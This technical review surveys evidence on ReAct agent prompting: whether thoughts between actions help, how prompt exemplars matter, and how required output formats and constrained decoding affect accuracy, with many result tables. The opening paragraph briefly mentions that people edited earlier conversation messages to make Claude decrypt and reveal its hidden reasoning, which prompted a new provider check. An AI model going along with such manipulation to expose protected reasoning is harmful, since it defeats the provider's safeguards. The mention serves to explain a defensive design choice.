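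Editing is harder still, because a user of Claude Fable 5.2 can't delete a false sentence from a thought the way Yao and colleagues did in ALFWorld. The readable text is a summary that the model never sees, and the program has to return the encrypted block of reasoning unmodified. Since the second half of 2026, Anthropic has also restricted changes to the surrounding text. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request fails if the program has altered the instructions, the tools or any message before a block of reasoning. This check applies to all accounts using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 that use any of four other models. Anthropic introduced it because people had edited earlier messages to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning.

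A supervisor can still add a message that corrects the model, but the false reasoning stays in the context. Alternatively, Anthropic can remove the affected blocks, and the model then continues without the reasoning they held. Both are cruder than deleting one sentence, but it's hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the 2022 evidence for thought editing comes from a single game. Developers who need to read and change everything can use an open model such as Qwen3, but they give up the strongest closed models.

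### Models without the training, and agents that only share the name

A model that never learned a tool format still needs one in its prompt, and so does a reasoning model whose tools are described in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI cautions that its advice for o3 and o4-mini may not hold when a developer describes the tools in free text instead of using the tool interface. The model then can't rely on what it learned about tool definitions, so it may need examples and an explicit output format, much like those in a ReAct prompt.

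The fine-tuning experiment suggests that the models that most need help from a prompt won't always get much from one. ReAct was the worst of the prompts tested on the small PaLM models. Where a developer can train the model, training on a few thousand good runs may help more than a better template. But at PaLM-540B's success rate with ReAct on HotpotQA, collecting 3,000 correct runs would take about 11,000 questions.

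The name "ReAct" is also used for agents that don't follow the original prompt format. LangGraph, a library from the company behind LangChain, has a function called `create_react_agent` that runs a loop of native tool calls with no "Thought" label or exemplars, while LangChain's older ReAct agent parses labeled lines of text. A study that reports results for "a ReAct agent" could mean either, and the two differ in both the format constraint and the step constraint. The distinction between prompting and training is also less clear for Qwen2, because its training included the format that a ReAct prompt uses.

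Reasoning models make the comparisons harder to interpret even when the prompt is copied faithfully. Claude Opus 5, which solved every ALFWorld game when Yu and colleagues gave it a ReAct prompt, reasons privately by default. Unless the researchers turned that off, the model could choose its next move before writing the thought required by the prompt. Its perfect score would then reflect trained reasoning at least as much as the ReAct prompt, and removing the written thoughts might not change the score.

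## Do the thoughts between actions improve the actions?

The effect of written thoughts is easiest to measure in models that can't reason privately first. In the best-known experiment on such models, Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati rewrote the exemplars in the original ALFWorld prompts in a dozen ways and tested them on four models. In their 2024 paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they concluded that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance.

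### Moving and emptying the thoughts

Verma and colleagues kept Yao's code, which puts two solved games of the same chore type in each prompt and limits each call to 100 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct each played 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus cost more to run, so they each played 60, ten of each chore type.

The test of interleaving combined all the thoughts in an exemplar into one thought at the start. An opening thought can't report that the player has just found a spray bottle, so that report was reworded as a conditional plan, "once I find a spray bottle, I need to take it." A more general version also replaced the names of things with phrases like "the object".

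Other changes kept the thoughts but altered their content. One reversed the order of the steps in each thought. Another replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock prompt-engineering phrase with no information about the task. A third showed two failed commands in the exemplars, with no advice on what to do next. A fourth added thoughts explaining why those commands had failed.

| Thoughts in the exemplars (success, %) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
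|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| All at the start, nothing named | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Steps reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands, no advice | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all three GPT models. GPT-4 won 26 of its 60 games instead of 14, and the two GPT-3.5 models gained 17 and 19 points, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance. Opus won four fewer games.

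With the placebo, both GPT-3.5 models stayed within four points of their original scores. GPT-4 won eight more games, which could be due to chance, while Opus won 16 fewer, a drop that probably wasn't due to chance.

### How far the conclusion holds

In every condition, the agents issued one command at a time and read the game's reply before choosing the next. An agent that lists the likely places for a spray bottle in its opening thought still finds out from each reply whether the bottle is there. So the study compares where the thoughts are placed and doesn't test whether an agent needs feedback between actions.

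Gathering the exemplars' thoughts at the start was also a smaller change than it sounds. The original apple exemplar, for instance, has only two thoughts, and the first is already at the start, so only the second moves. Verma and colleagues changed only the exemplars, and the program accepts a thought on any turn, so an agent could still write one in the middle of a game.

They also did not test a prompt without thoughts, so the results can show that one kind of thought did as well as another, but not whether including thoughts is better than leaving them out.

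GPT-4 solved only 23.3% of the games with standard ReAct, while the much older GPT-3 had solved 78.4% in the 2022 experiments, so something in the set-up probably lowered the newer models' scores. Yao's prompts suit a model that continues a text, as GPT-3 did, and the chat models may have had trouble with the format. Claude 3 Haiku never produced a valid command. The next command was invalid after 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts and 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can't act on their own thoughts, but they give no error rate for commands that did not follow a thought, so the models may have been bad at writing commands in general. A prompt with fewer thoughts also leaves more turns for playing.

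The results for Opus fit the conclusion poorly. It was the strongest model under standard ReAct and the only one whose success rate fell when the thoughts moved, and it lost almost half its wins when they became empty. The paper describes its fall to 50% and 46.6% when the thoughts moved as a slight dip, but when the same two scores appear after a change of exemplars, it describes Opus as severely affected. With 60 games per condition, a comparison near a 50% success rate will reliably detect only gaps of about 26 points or more, so the data give little support to either description.

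The evidence supports only the narrower claim that in ALFWorld, with GPT models from 2023 and 2024 and thoughts of a few sentences, an opening plan did at least as well as thoughts spread through the game.

### Exemplars that resemble the test

Verma and colleagues attribute ReAct's success to the similarity between the solved example games in the prompt and the test game. Their evidence comes from prompts that keep the standard thoughts but change the example games.

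| Solved games in the prompt (success, %) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same chore (standard) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One of the same chore, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Two of another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Six, one of each chore | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| Same chore, synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
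| Same chore, new goal location, pointless repeats | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Same chore, shortest possible solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |

Every model's success rate fell below 7% when both exemplars came from another chore. The chores share most of their commands, so a model that understood the game should have coped. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the test asked for two, which only required repeating the chore. Its success rate at putting one object somewhere fell from 18% to zero when the exemplars showed how to heat an object, although heating includes putting the object in a microwave.

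The smaller changes had less consistent effects. Replacing "cabinet" with "cupboard" and making about 35 similar swaps severely hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance but did not affect GPT-3.5-Instruct's. One mismatched exemplar seriously hurt only GPT-3.5-Instruct, although the paper describes a drop across models.

Interleaved prompts and prompts with all the thoughts at the start both relied on a solved example of the right type of game. When Verma and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5-Turbo with the thoughts at the start, success fell from 46.6% to 28.3% with one mismatched exemplar and to 10.4% with two. This reliance undercuts the idea that a ReAct prompt gives a model a general ability to plan, and it supports the suspicion that PaLM used the thoughts in its ALFWorld exemplars as templates.

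Stronger models seem to depend much less on the match between the example and the task. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) also ran ReAct on the 134 ALFWorld games, and GPT-4o solved 85.1% of them. The ALFWorld example they print shows the simplest chore, putting a spray bottle on a toilet, while the test covers all six types. Their prompt also tells the model to think about its situation and plan before it acts, so it doesn't have to infer the method from the example.

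### One thought at the start, or one before every action

Kim and colleagues included the baseline that the 2024 study lacked. They compared an agent that writes no thoughts, an agent that plans on the first turn and then only acts, and a ReAct agent that thinks on every turn. All three read the result of each action. The last column shows their own method, also called ReflAct, which changes what the thoughts contain. ScienceWorld is a text game where the player does school science experiments.

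| Model (success on ALFWorld / ScienceWorld, %) | No thoughts | First turn only | Every turn (ReAct) | Every turn (ReflAct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 / 50.2 | 85.8 / 55.0 | 85.1 / 55.9 | 93.3 / 57.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 / 21.8 | 59.0 / 35.5 | 53.0 / 37.0 | 66.4 / 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 / 46.4 | 81.3 / 52.6 | 81.3 / 53.1 | 83.6 / 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 / 14.2 | 30.6 / 14.7 | 29.1 / 27.5 | 60.5 / 33.2 |

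ReAct beat the agent without thoughts in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 28 points, but most of that gain came from the first thought. On ALFWorld, the agent that planned once did as well as ReAct or slightly better with every model, which agrees with Verma and colleagues. On ScienceWorld, it came within two points of ReAct with three of the models. The exception was the smallest model, which gained almost nothing there from an opening plan but 13 points from thinking on every turn. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to retain a plan and follow it.

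Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Think?* that some thoughts supported only the next action, while others supported actions for several turns. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, kept the reasoning up to a chosen turn and deleted the rest, leaving the actions and results in place. Then they had the model write each later action four times and counted how often the new action matched the original.

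They used this to train the model to think less often. Their method removes a thought from a successful run if doing so barely lowers the probability of the current action and all later ones, then trains the model on what is left. The resulting agent performed about as well as one with ordinary training and used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark. Prompting alone didn't achieve this savings. With a sparse version of ReAct, the untrained model scored within about three points of standard ReAct on all four benchmarks, but it wrote nearly as much reasoning on three of them and much more on the fourth. So a model can do without many of its thoughts, but it may need training to leave out the right ones.

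Other comparisons of acting with and without thoughts are less favourable to ReAct. *SkillGen* (2025), which puts lessons from earlier tasks into the prompt, tested both on ScienceWorld using GPT-4o-mini, with a limit of 20 actions. Thoughts raised the success rate from 40.2% to 43.4% but lowered goal completion from 25.3% to 23.0%. In Kim's experiment, the same model gained 15 points from thoughts on ScienceWorld. Perhaps the lessons in SkillGen's prompt already supplied much of what the thoughts would have worked out.

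*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, acting without thoughts beat ReAct on ScienceWorld, with 10 successes in 60 tasks against 3, and on WebShop, with 18 in 100 against 12. The average WebShop score, which includes partial credit, was 57.6 without thoughts and 21.7 with them. A gap that large suggests that many ReAct runs ended without buying anything, since even a poor purchase usually earns some credit. Each run was limited to 15 steps. ReAct was still ahead on ALFWorld, 85.1% to 79.9%.

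### Reflecting on the situation instead of planning the next move

If the content of a thought matters, a better kind of thought should produce better actions. Kim and colleagues argue that ReAct's thoughts plan the next action without keeping track of the agent's situation. In one ALFWorld game, the agent needed a soap bar and had found only a soap bottle in a cabinet. It put the bottle back, then decided in its next thought to look for the bar in the same cabinet.

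ReflAct replaces the instruction to plan with an instruction to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before acting. In a ReAct exemplar, the thought is that the player has found a spray bottle and should take it. In the ReflAct version, the thought is that the player is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings the task closer to completion. The same command follows both thoughts.

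Kim and colleagues report an average relative improvement over ReAct of 36.4% across four models on ALFWorld. Most of that comes from the smallest Llama model, whose success rate doubled from 29.1% to 60.5%. The other three models gained 2, 8 and 13 points. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4o gained two points and GPT-4o-mini gained none.

A test on the Llama 8B model suggests why reflection might work. Agents that only reported their current state, the goal, or both did worse than ReAct. Agents had to relate their state to the goal to get the benefit. This fits the 2022 result that ReAct-IM, whose thoughts were status reports, did worse than ReAct with free-form thoughts.

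Zhao and colleagues later tested ReflAct on 60 ScienceWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V4-flash, using the same exemplars, step limit and other settings as for ReAct. The partial score rose from 27.5 to 31.9, and the agent took 27% fewer steps. Each method completed 3 of the 60 tasks. The completion rate may be hard to raise because some ScienceWorld mistakes can't be undone. For example, an agent can end the task immediately by focusing on the object under test before the thermometer.

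That comparison is the cleanest test of ReflAct outside the paper that introduced it, but it isn't conclusive. In its main results, *MetaAct* reports the same ReAct score on the same 60 tasks but a different ReflAct score, 44.1 with 8 successes. The difference between the two ReflAct scores is larger than the gain in the matched test. The main results also put ReflAct well behind ReAct on ALFWorld, at 71.6% against 85.1%, although Kim and colleagues reported some of their largest gains there. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, as Kim and colleagues were in 2025, so neither paper is a neutral source. The evidence that reflection beats planning is therefore good for small models of the Llama 3.1 generation and weak for current ones.

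### When the thought has something to work out

An ALFWorld player rarely has to deduce anything difficult from the record, so it has little need for thoughts. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task where the next safe action depends on a deduction. An agent has to move unlocked files into an archive and never touch a locked one. At the start, it sees whether each file is locked. A background job then occasionally toggles a file's lock and reports which file it toggled, but not whether that file is now locked. The record always contains enough information to work out which files are locked.

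One experiment used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasoning a developer can switch on or off. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning before each action, about 2% did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

The more informative test froze 400 moments from real runs and changed only the text that stood between the record and the command.

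| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, % of attempts that broke the rule | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 40 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47 | 40 |
| Reasoning written in a different run | 82 | 40 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

Adding dots did not help, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come from the extra length. Reasoning from another run sounded relevant but either didn't help or made things worse. With a correct table of the locks, the model still moved files listed as locked. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning both works out the current state and connects it to what the rules allow.

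Agents also fail to act on what they know in other settings. When Zhao and colleagues wrote the correct rule into the ScienceWorld prompt, the agent still broke it in 70% of tasks, the same rate as without it. The violations stopped only when a program blocked the forbidden action.

Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped reasoning between two copies of the same history that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning for the locked copy, Qwen3-8B never moved the file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked copy, it moved the file in 43 pairs, even though the history still showed that the file was locked. A thought can therefore control the next action, and so improve or worsen it, as the edited ALFWorld thoughts suggested in 2022.

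*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small maze with a key and a locked door. When the researchers cut the reasoning off partway and forced a choice, reasoning transplanted from a different decision redirected the move. They also tracked the model's preferred move through each chain of reasoning, and found that it changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. The model therefore used the first half of its reasoning to choose a move and usually kept that move through the second half.

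Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the placebo result for the GPT models. In ALFWorld the exemplars demonstrated the whole procedure, so the models did almost as well with empty thoughts. The file task has no worked solution to copy, and its correct answer changes during the run. Thinking also helps on puzzles with a hidden rule. In the ARC experiment, removing a think tool lowered the score by 5.75 points, and *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* gives a plausible range of 2.5 to 9 points for the loss. The model's private reasoning was off throughout. Only the agents that wrote the final program lost the tool, while those that looked for patterns kept it, so the experiment may understate the benefit of written thoughts.

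### Thoughts left over from earlier turns

A ReAct prompt keeps every thought, and an old thought can help or mislead. Mouseli and Moayedi found that when Qwen3-8B also reasoned afresh, keeping its earlier reasoning lowered its violation rate by only half a percentage point over eight turns, but from 4.6% to 1.7% over sixteen.

Notes can mislead the model when they go out of date. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and then an announced toggle locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 10 cases if its notes had been deleted and in 31 if they were still in the prompt. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21. Labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence halved these errors when the model reasoned.

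On longer office, coding, security and web tasks, *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that deleting all earlier thinking raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718 and cut the input by 63.6%. Deleting only selected parts scored 0.738, but with 80 tasks, the differences between the deletion methods are too small to interpret. OpenAI, by contrast, measured a gain of about 3% on SWE-bench from returning earlier reasoning to the model. Both results may be right, because the value of an old thought depends on how much has changed since the agent wrote it. Both measure the effect of keeping earlier thoughts, not of thinking before each action, since an agent can think before every action and discard each thought afterwards.

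### An experiment that could settle it

Kim and colleagues varied how often the agent thinks, and Mouseli and Moayedi varied what the thought contains, but in different tasks and with different models. A decisive experiment would combine the two. It would use a strong model with private reasoning switched off, show it the result of every action in every condition, and vary only the thoughts:

- no thoughts
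- a thought on the first turn only
- a thought before every action
- a thought whenever the model chooses to write one
- filler as long as the thoughts it replaces
- thoughts taken from a different run of the same kind of task

The later thoughts would be unnecessary if thinking before every action did no better than thinking once, and the content of the thoughts wouldn't matter if filler text did as well as real ones. For both comparisons, the prompt should contain instructions but no solved examples, so that the model can't copy a procedure, and thoughts shouldn't count towards the turn limit.

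The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of conditions. An opening plan should be enough when the agent can foresee the steps, as in most household chores. Later thoughts should help more when a result changes what the agent needs to do, as in the Apple Remote question or the file task. An experiment needs both kinds of task, because using only one would probably favour either the opening plan or the later thoughts.

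Testing whether the thoughts improve the actions also requires many more runs than these studies used. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference near a 50% success rate, a study needs about 1,600 runs per condition, or fewer if every condition uses the same tasks. ALFWorld's standard test has 134 games, and current models solve nearly all of them, so it can no longer show a difference between the conditions.

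## Does the required output format lower accuracy?

A ReAct prompt makes the model write its actions in a syntax that a program can parse, and some researchers argue that any such requirement makes a model reason worse. The prompt also makes the model stop after each action, which may account for some of ReAct's reasoning errors, but the researchers' claim concerns only the format. Most of the evidence comes from single-turn tests without tools, where the stopping rule doesn't apply. The model answers a question once in free text and once in a format such as JSON, which puts data in named fields between braces and quotation marks, and the researchers compare the scores.

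### Where the worry came from

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting a formatted answer. The strictest was JSON mode, in which the provider guarantees valid JSON. A looser method only described the format in the prompt. In the loosest, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer to the required format. Reasoning declined significantly under the format restrictions, but answering first and converting afterwards scored almost the same as free text.

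Strict formats sometimes help. *Let Me Speak Freely?* also reports that JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on DDXPlus, a test of choosing a medical diagnosis from a list, perhaps because the format ruled out answers not on the list.

Kurt disputed the main finding in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Kurt reran the tests on the same datasets, found that structured output did better than free text, and blamed the original result on prompts that differed in more than the format. Kurt's employer has a commercial interest in that answer, but the objection is a good one because a prompt that describes the task badly will lower the score whether or not it also asks for JSON.

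Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) matched the prompts more carefully in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks, gave every format the same two parts (reasoning, then answer), and varied the wording of the instructions separately to see whether it mattered more. They found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

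Those 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, because Yuan and colleagues judged each pairing of a task with a format at two significance thresholds. Format made a detectable difference in two comparisons at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold. Chance alone would produce one or two. In one of the three, YAML, another data notation, raised GPT-4o's accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%.

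This is good evidence that a simple format had little effect on GPT-4o's accuracy on these tasks. But three of the tasks were nearly too easy to show a loss, since the model scored 94% or more on each in free text. Yuan and colleagues also found that smaller models were more sensitive, with an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios, while o3, a reasoning model, was consistently unaffected.

### Constrained decoding

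A program can get formatted output by asking for it, or it can make any other output impossible. The second method is constrained decoding. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The program checks each token against a grammar, which is a formal description of the allowed output, and removes those that would break it. Write $c$ for the text so far, and let $v(t)$ be 1 if the grammar allows token $t$ as the next one and 0 if it doesn't. The model then picks token $t$ with probability

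$$q(t) = \frac{p(t \mid c)\, v(t)}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid c)\, v(s)}$$

where $p$ is the model's original probability and the sum runs over all tokens $s$. Dividing by the sum scales the remaining probabilities up so that they add to one.

The check looks only one token ahead, and this can change the answer. Suppose the grammar accepts only whole numbers, and that without it the model would answer 3.5 in 89% of samples, 4 in 10% and 3 in 1%. All three answers begin with a digit the grammar allows, so the model still writes 3 first in 90% of samples. The grammar then blocks the decimal point, so the answer ends there. The model therefore answers 3 in 90% of samples, up from 1% without the grammar.

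An alternative is to let the model answer freely and discard every answer that breaks the grammar. Ten out of eleven of the remaining answers would be 4. In symbols, if $L$ is the set of all legal outputs, each whole output $y$ in $L$ gets the probability

$$r(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{z \in L} p(z)}$$

Nobody can compute this exactly for long outputs, so researchers have developed approximations. These make sense if the token-by-token check causes most of the loss in accuracy.

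### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested that assumption in *The Format Tax* by separating the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They ran ten models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For each format other than free text, they requested the format in the prompt and ran the models with and without constrained decoding. They call the drop from the free-text score the format tax.

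The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three tests and four formats, in percentage points. The first six models are open, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Free text (%) | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
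| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (enforced for JSON only) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (enforced for JSON only) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Lee and colleagues compared formatted answers with free text 144 times for the open models. Accuracy differed significantly in 76 comparisons, and the formatted answers were worse in 72 of those. Chance would produce about seven significant differences, split roughly evenly between better and worse. Most of the losses were in mathematics and the logic puzzles.

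Asking the open models for the format lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but those valid answers were no more accurate. A better decoder could therefore recover only the 1.6 points lost to enforcement.

Asking for a format seems to lower accuracy partly by shortening the answer. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the answer much shorter or much longer, whether or not the format was enforced.

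Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and they gained on the logic puzzles, where a required reasoning field seems to have helped. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers enforced any format other than JSON. On mathematics with XML, it fell by 59 points because the model wrote in the answer field that it would solve the problem, instead of giving a solution. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on structured output only in JSON.

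Enforcing the required format also did more harm than asking for it in a newer test of three open models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) used 200 grade-school mathematics problems and five runs per condition. Luv Verma is not the Verma of the ALFWorld study.

| Model | Free text (%) | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
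| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models and cost the third 3.4 points. Enforcing it then cost 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points.

Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, and its results help explain the disagreement. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, asking for JSON lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics by about nine points. On grade-school problems, its accuracy rose by four points. The difficulty of the problems probably matters, though the prompts and software also differed. Neither study supports a general rule about whether the request or the enforcement lowers accuracy more. The 25-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B is a good reason to test each model before enforcing a grammar on it.

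Verma's first attempt showed a large format effect that was really caused by the token limit. Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, compared with its usual 92% or so on these problems, because Verma had left the model's private reasoning on and it hit the limit before the model reached an answer. Turning the reasoning off fixed the problem. The same error can affect any comparison in which one format needs more tokens than the other.

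### Long schemas and token limits

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss of accuracy from a required format depends on how much capacity the model has to spare after solving the problem. A model writing JSON has to track brackets, quotation marks and field order while working out the solution. According to Fan, a strong model can do both, but a model at its limit reasons worse.

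Fan's main test used 100 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics collection. The 1,774-character JSON prompt required fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. The free-text prompt was a single line asking the model to think step by step.

Those prompts differ in length and content as well as format, which was Kurt's objection to the 2024 study. So Fan added a prose prompt as a control, which asked for the same analysis in about as much detail but let the model write it as ordinary text.

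| Model | Free text (%) | Detailed prose | Long JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed prose prompt lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and JSON lowered it by another 28. For GPT-4o-mini, the drops were about 9 and 19 points. Neither lowered Sonnet's accuracy.

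Much of Haiku's loss came from the token limit. At 2,048 tokens per answer, 49% of its JSON answers were cut off. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, only 2% were cut off, and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%. That is within five points of free text and slightly above the prose control, which seems to have run at the lower limit. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence that reasoning and formatting compete, because none of its answers reached the limit and quadrupling it raised the score only from 34% to 36%.

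The result for Sonnet is less reliable than it looks. Fan later reran the long JSON prompt on Sonnet and got 60% and 63%, while Sonnet's scores with the other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic ran the model, not to the format. But a drop that occurs only with the long JSON prompt would be a format effect, whatever caused it.

Fan also varied the size of the schema, the description of the fields the output must contain. The shortest schema had only an answer field, the next added a reasoning field, and the medium one listed the steps.

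| Model | Free text (%) | Answer only | One reasoning field | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

JSON did not measurably lower these models' accuracy when the schema had one reasoning field. This also explains why Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in the study by Lee and colleagues but lost 36 points in Fan's. Lee and colleagues used short schemas with a reasoning field and an answer field, much like Fan's second version.

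GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17% with the answer-only schema because the schema left the model no room to work out the answer. The difficulty of writing JSON doesn't explain the drop, since that schema is the easiest to satisfy.

Fan's capacity explanation fits GPT-4o-mini, which lost accuracy on every test except the easy one, but it fits Haiku less well. Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same in free text, so one could not have predicted from accuracy alone that only Haiku would fail. Fan points out that Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens on the problems both models got right, against 665 for Haiku, and takes this as a sign that Sonnet had spare capacity. But this difference would also be expected if the token limit caused Haiku's failure.

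Stronger models may still lose some accuracy on harder problems when the output format is fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% with JSON on 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. Chance could explain this difference of seven problems.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, separating them should restore the lost accuracy. Fan tested this with a prompt that told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then rewrite its solution as JSON in the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, recovering about 80% of the loss from its free-text accuracy of 89.0%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering 87% of its loss. GPT-4o did slightly better than in free text, perhaps because the two-phase instructions gave it more guidance than a single line had.

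Lee and colleagues separated answering from formatting more completely. The model first answered a prompt that didn't mention a format, and a second call asked it to put the answer into JSON or another format. Across 72 comparisons on open models, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 comparisons and fell significantly in 2.

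Some of that gain probably isn't due to the separation. The second call included the question again, so the model could correct its first answer. The result often beat free text, which removing a format penalty can't explain. On the science questions, for example, Qwen3 8B scored seven points higher than it did with free text.

Accuracy also rose, by an average of 9.2 points, when Lee and colleagues let the open models reason privately before giving the formatted answer, although it fell significantly in 11 of the 72 comparisons. The prompt still asked for the format from the start, so a model can read a format request early and still reason well if it reasons before it has to comply. This may be why o3 was unaffected in the tests by Yuan and colleagues.

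A forced function call requires the model to respond with a tool call. Fan gave GPT-4o-mini a tool for submitting the answer to a mathematics problem and forced the model to use it. Accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model wrote only the call's arguments, with no reasoning before them, and its median token use fell from 752 to 328.

The same model scored 57% when it could choose whether to call the tool, but called it on only 8 of 100 problems. GPT-4o wrote both text and a call on 70 of 100 problems, and was as accurate as with free text. Haiku did as well with Claude's ordinary tool interface, which allows text before a call, as without a tool. Accuracy therefore drops because the reasoning is missing, and the tool call itself does little harm.

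A forced call should lower accuracy less when the call needs little thought. Most searches in a HotpotQA run just name the next thing to look up, while the final answer may depend on everything the agent has found. The actions-only run of the Apple Remote question failed at the final answer.

### Choosing tools in plain language

The studies so far measured answers to questions, but an agent has to choose tools. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced JSON tool calls with ordinary text. Its prompt describes the tools and tells the model to write a line of thinking, then the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. A simple parser runs the tools marked YES, and a separate step then writes the reply to the user.

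"Natural Language Tools" compared having models choose tools in plain language with using their built-in tool calling. It tested ten models as a customer service agent for an invented music venue and as a mental health assistant. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Accuracy was 69.1% with built-in tool calling and 87.5% with plain language. Open models gained 26.1 points and closed ones 10.6. Kimi K2 gained the most, going from about 40% to 90%.

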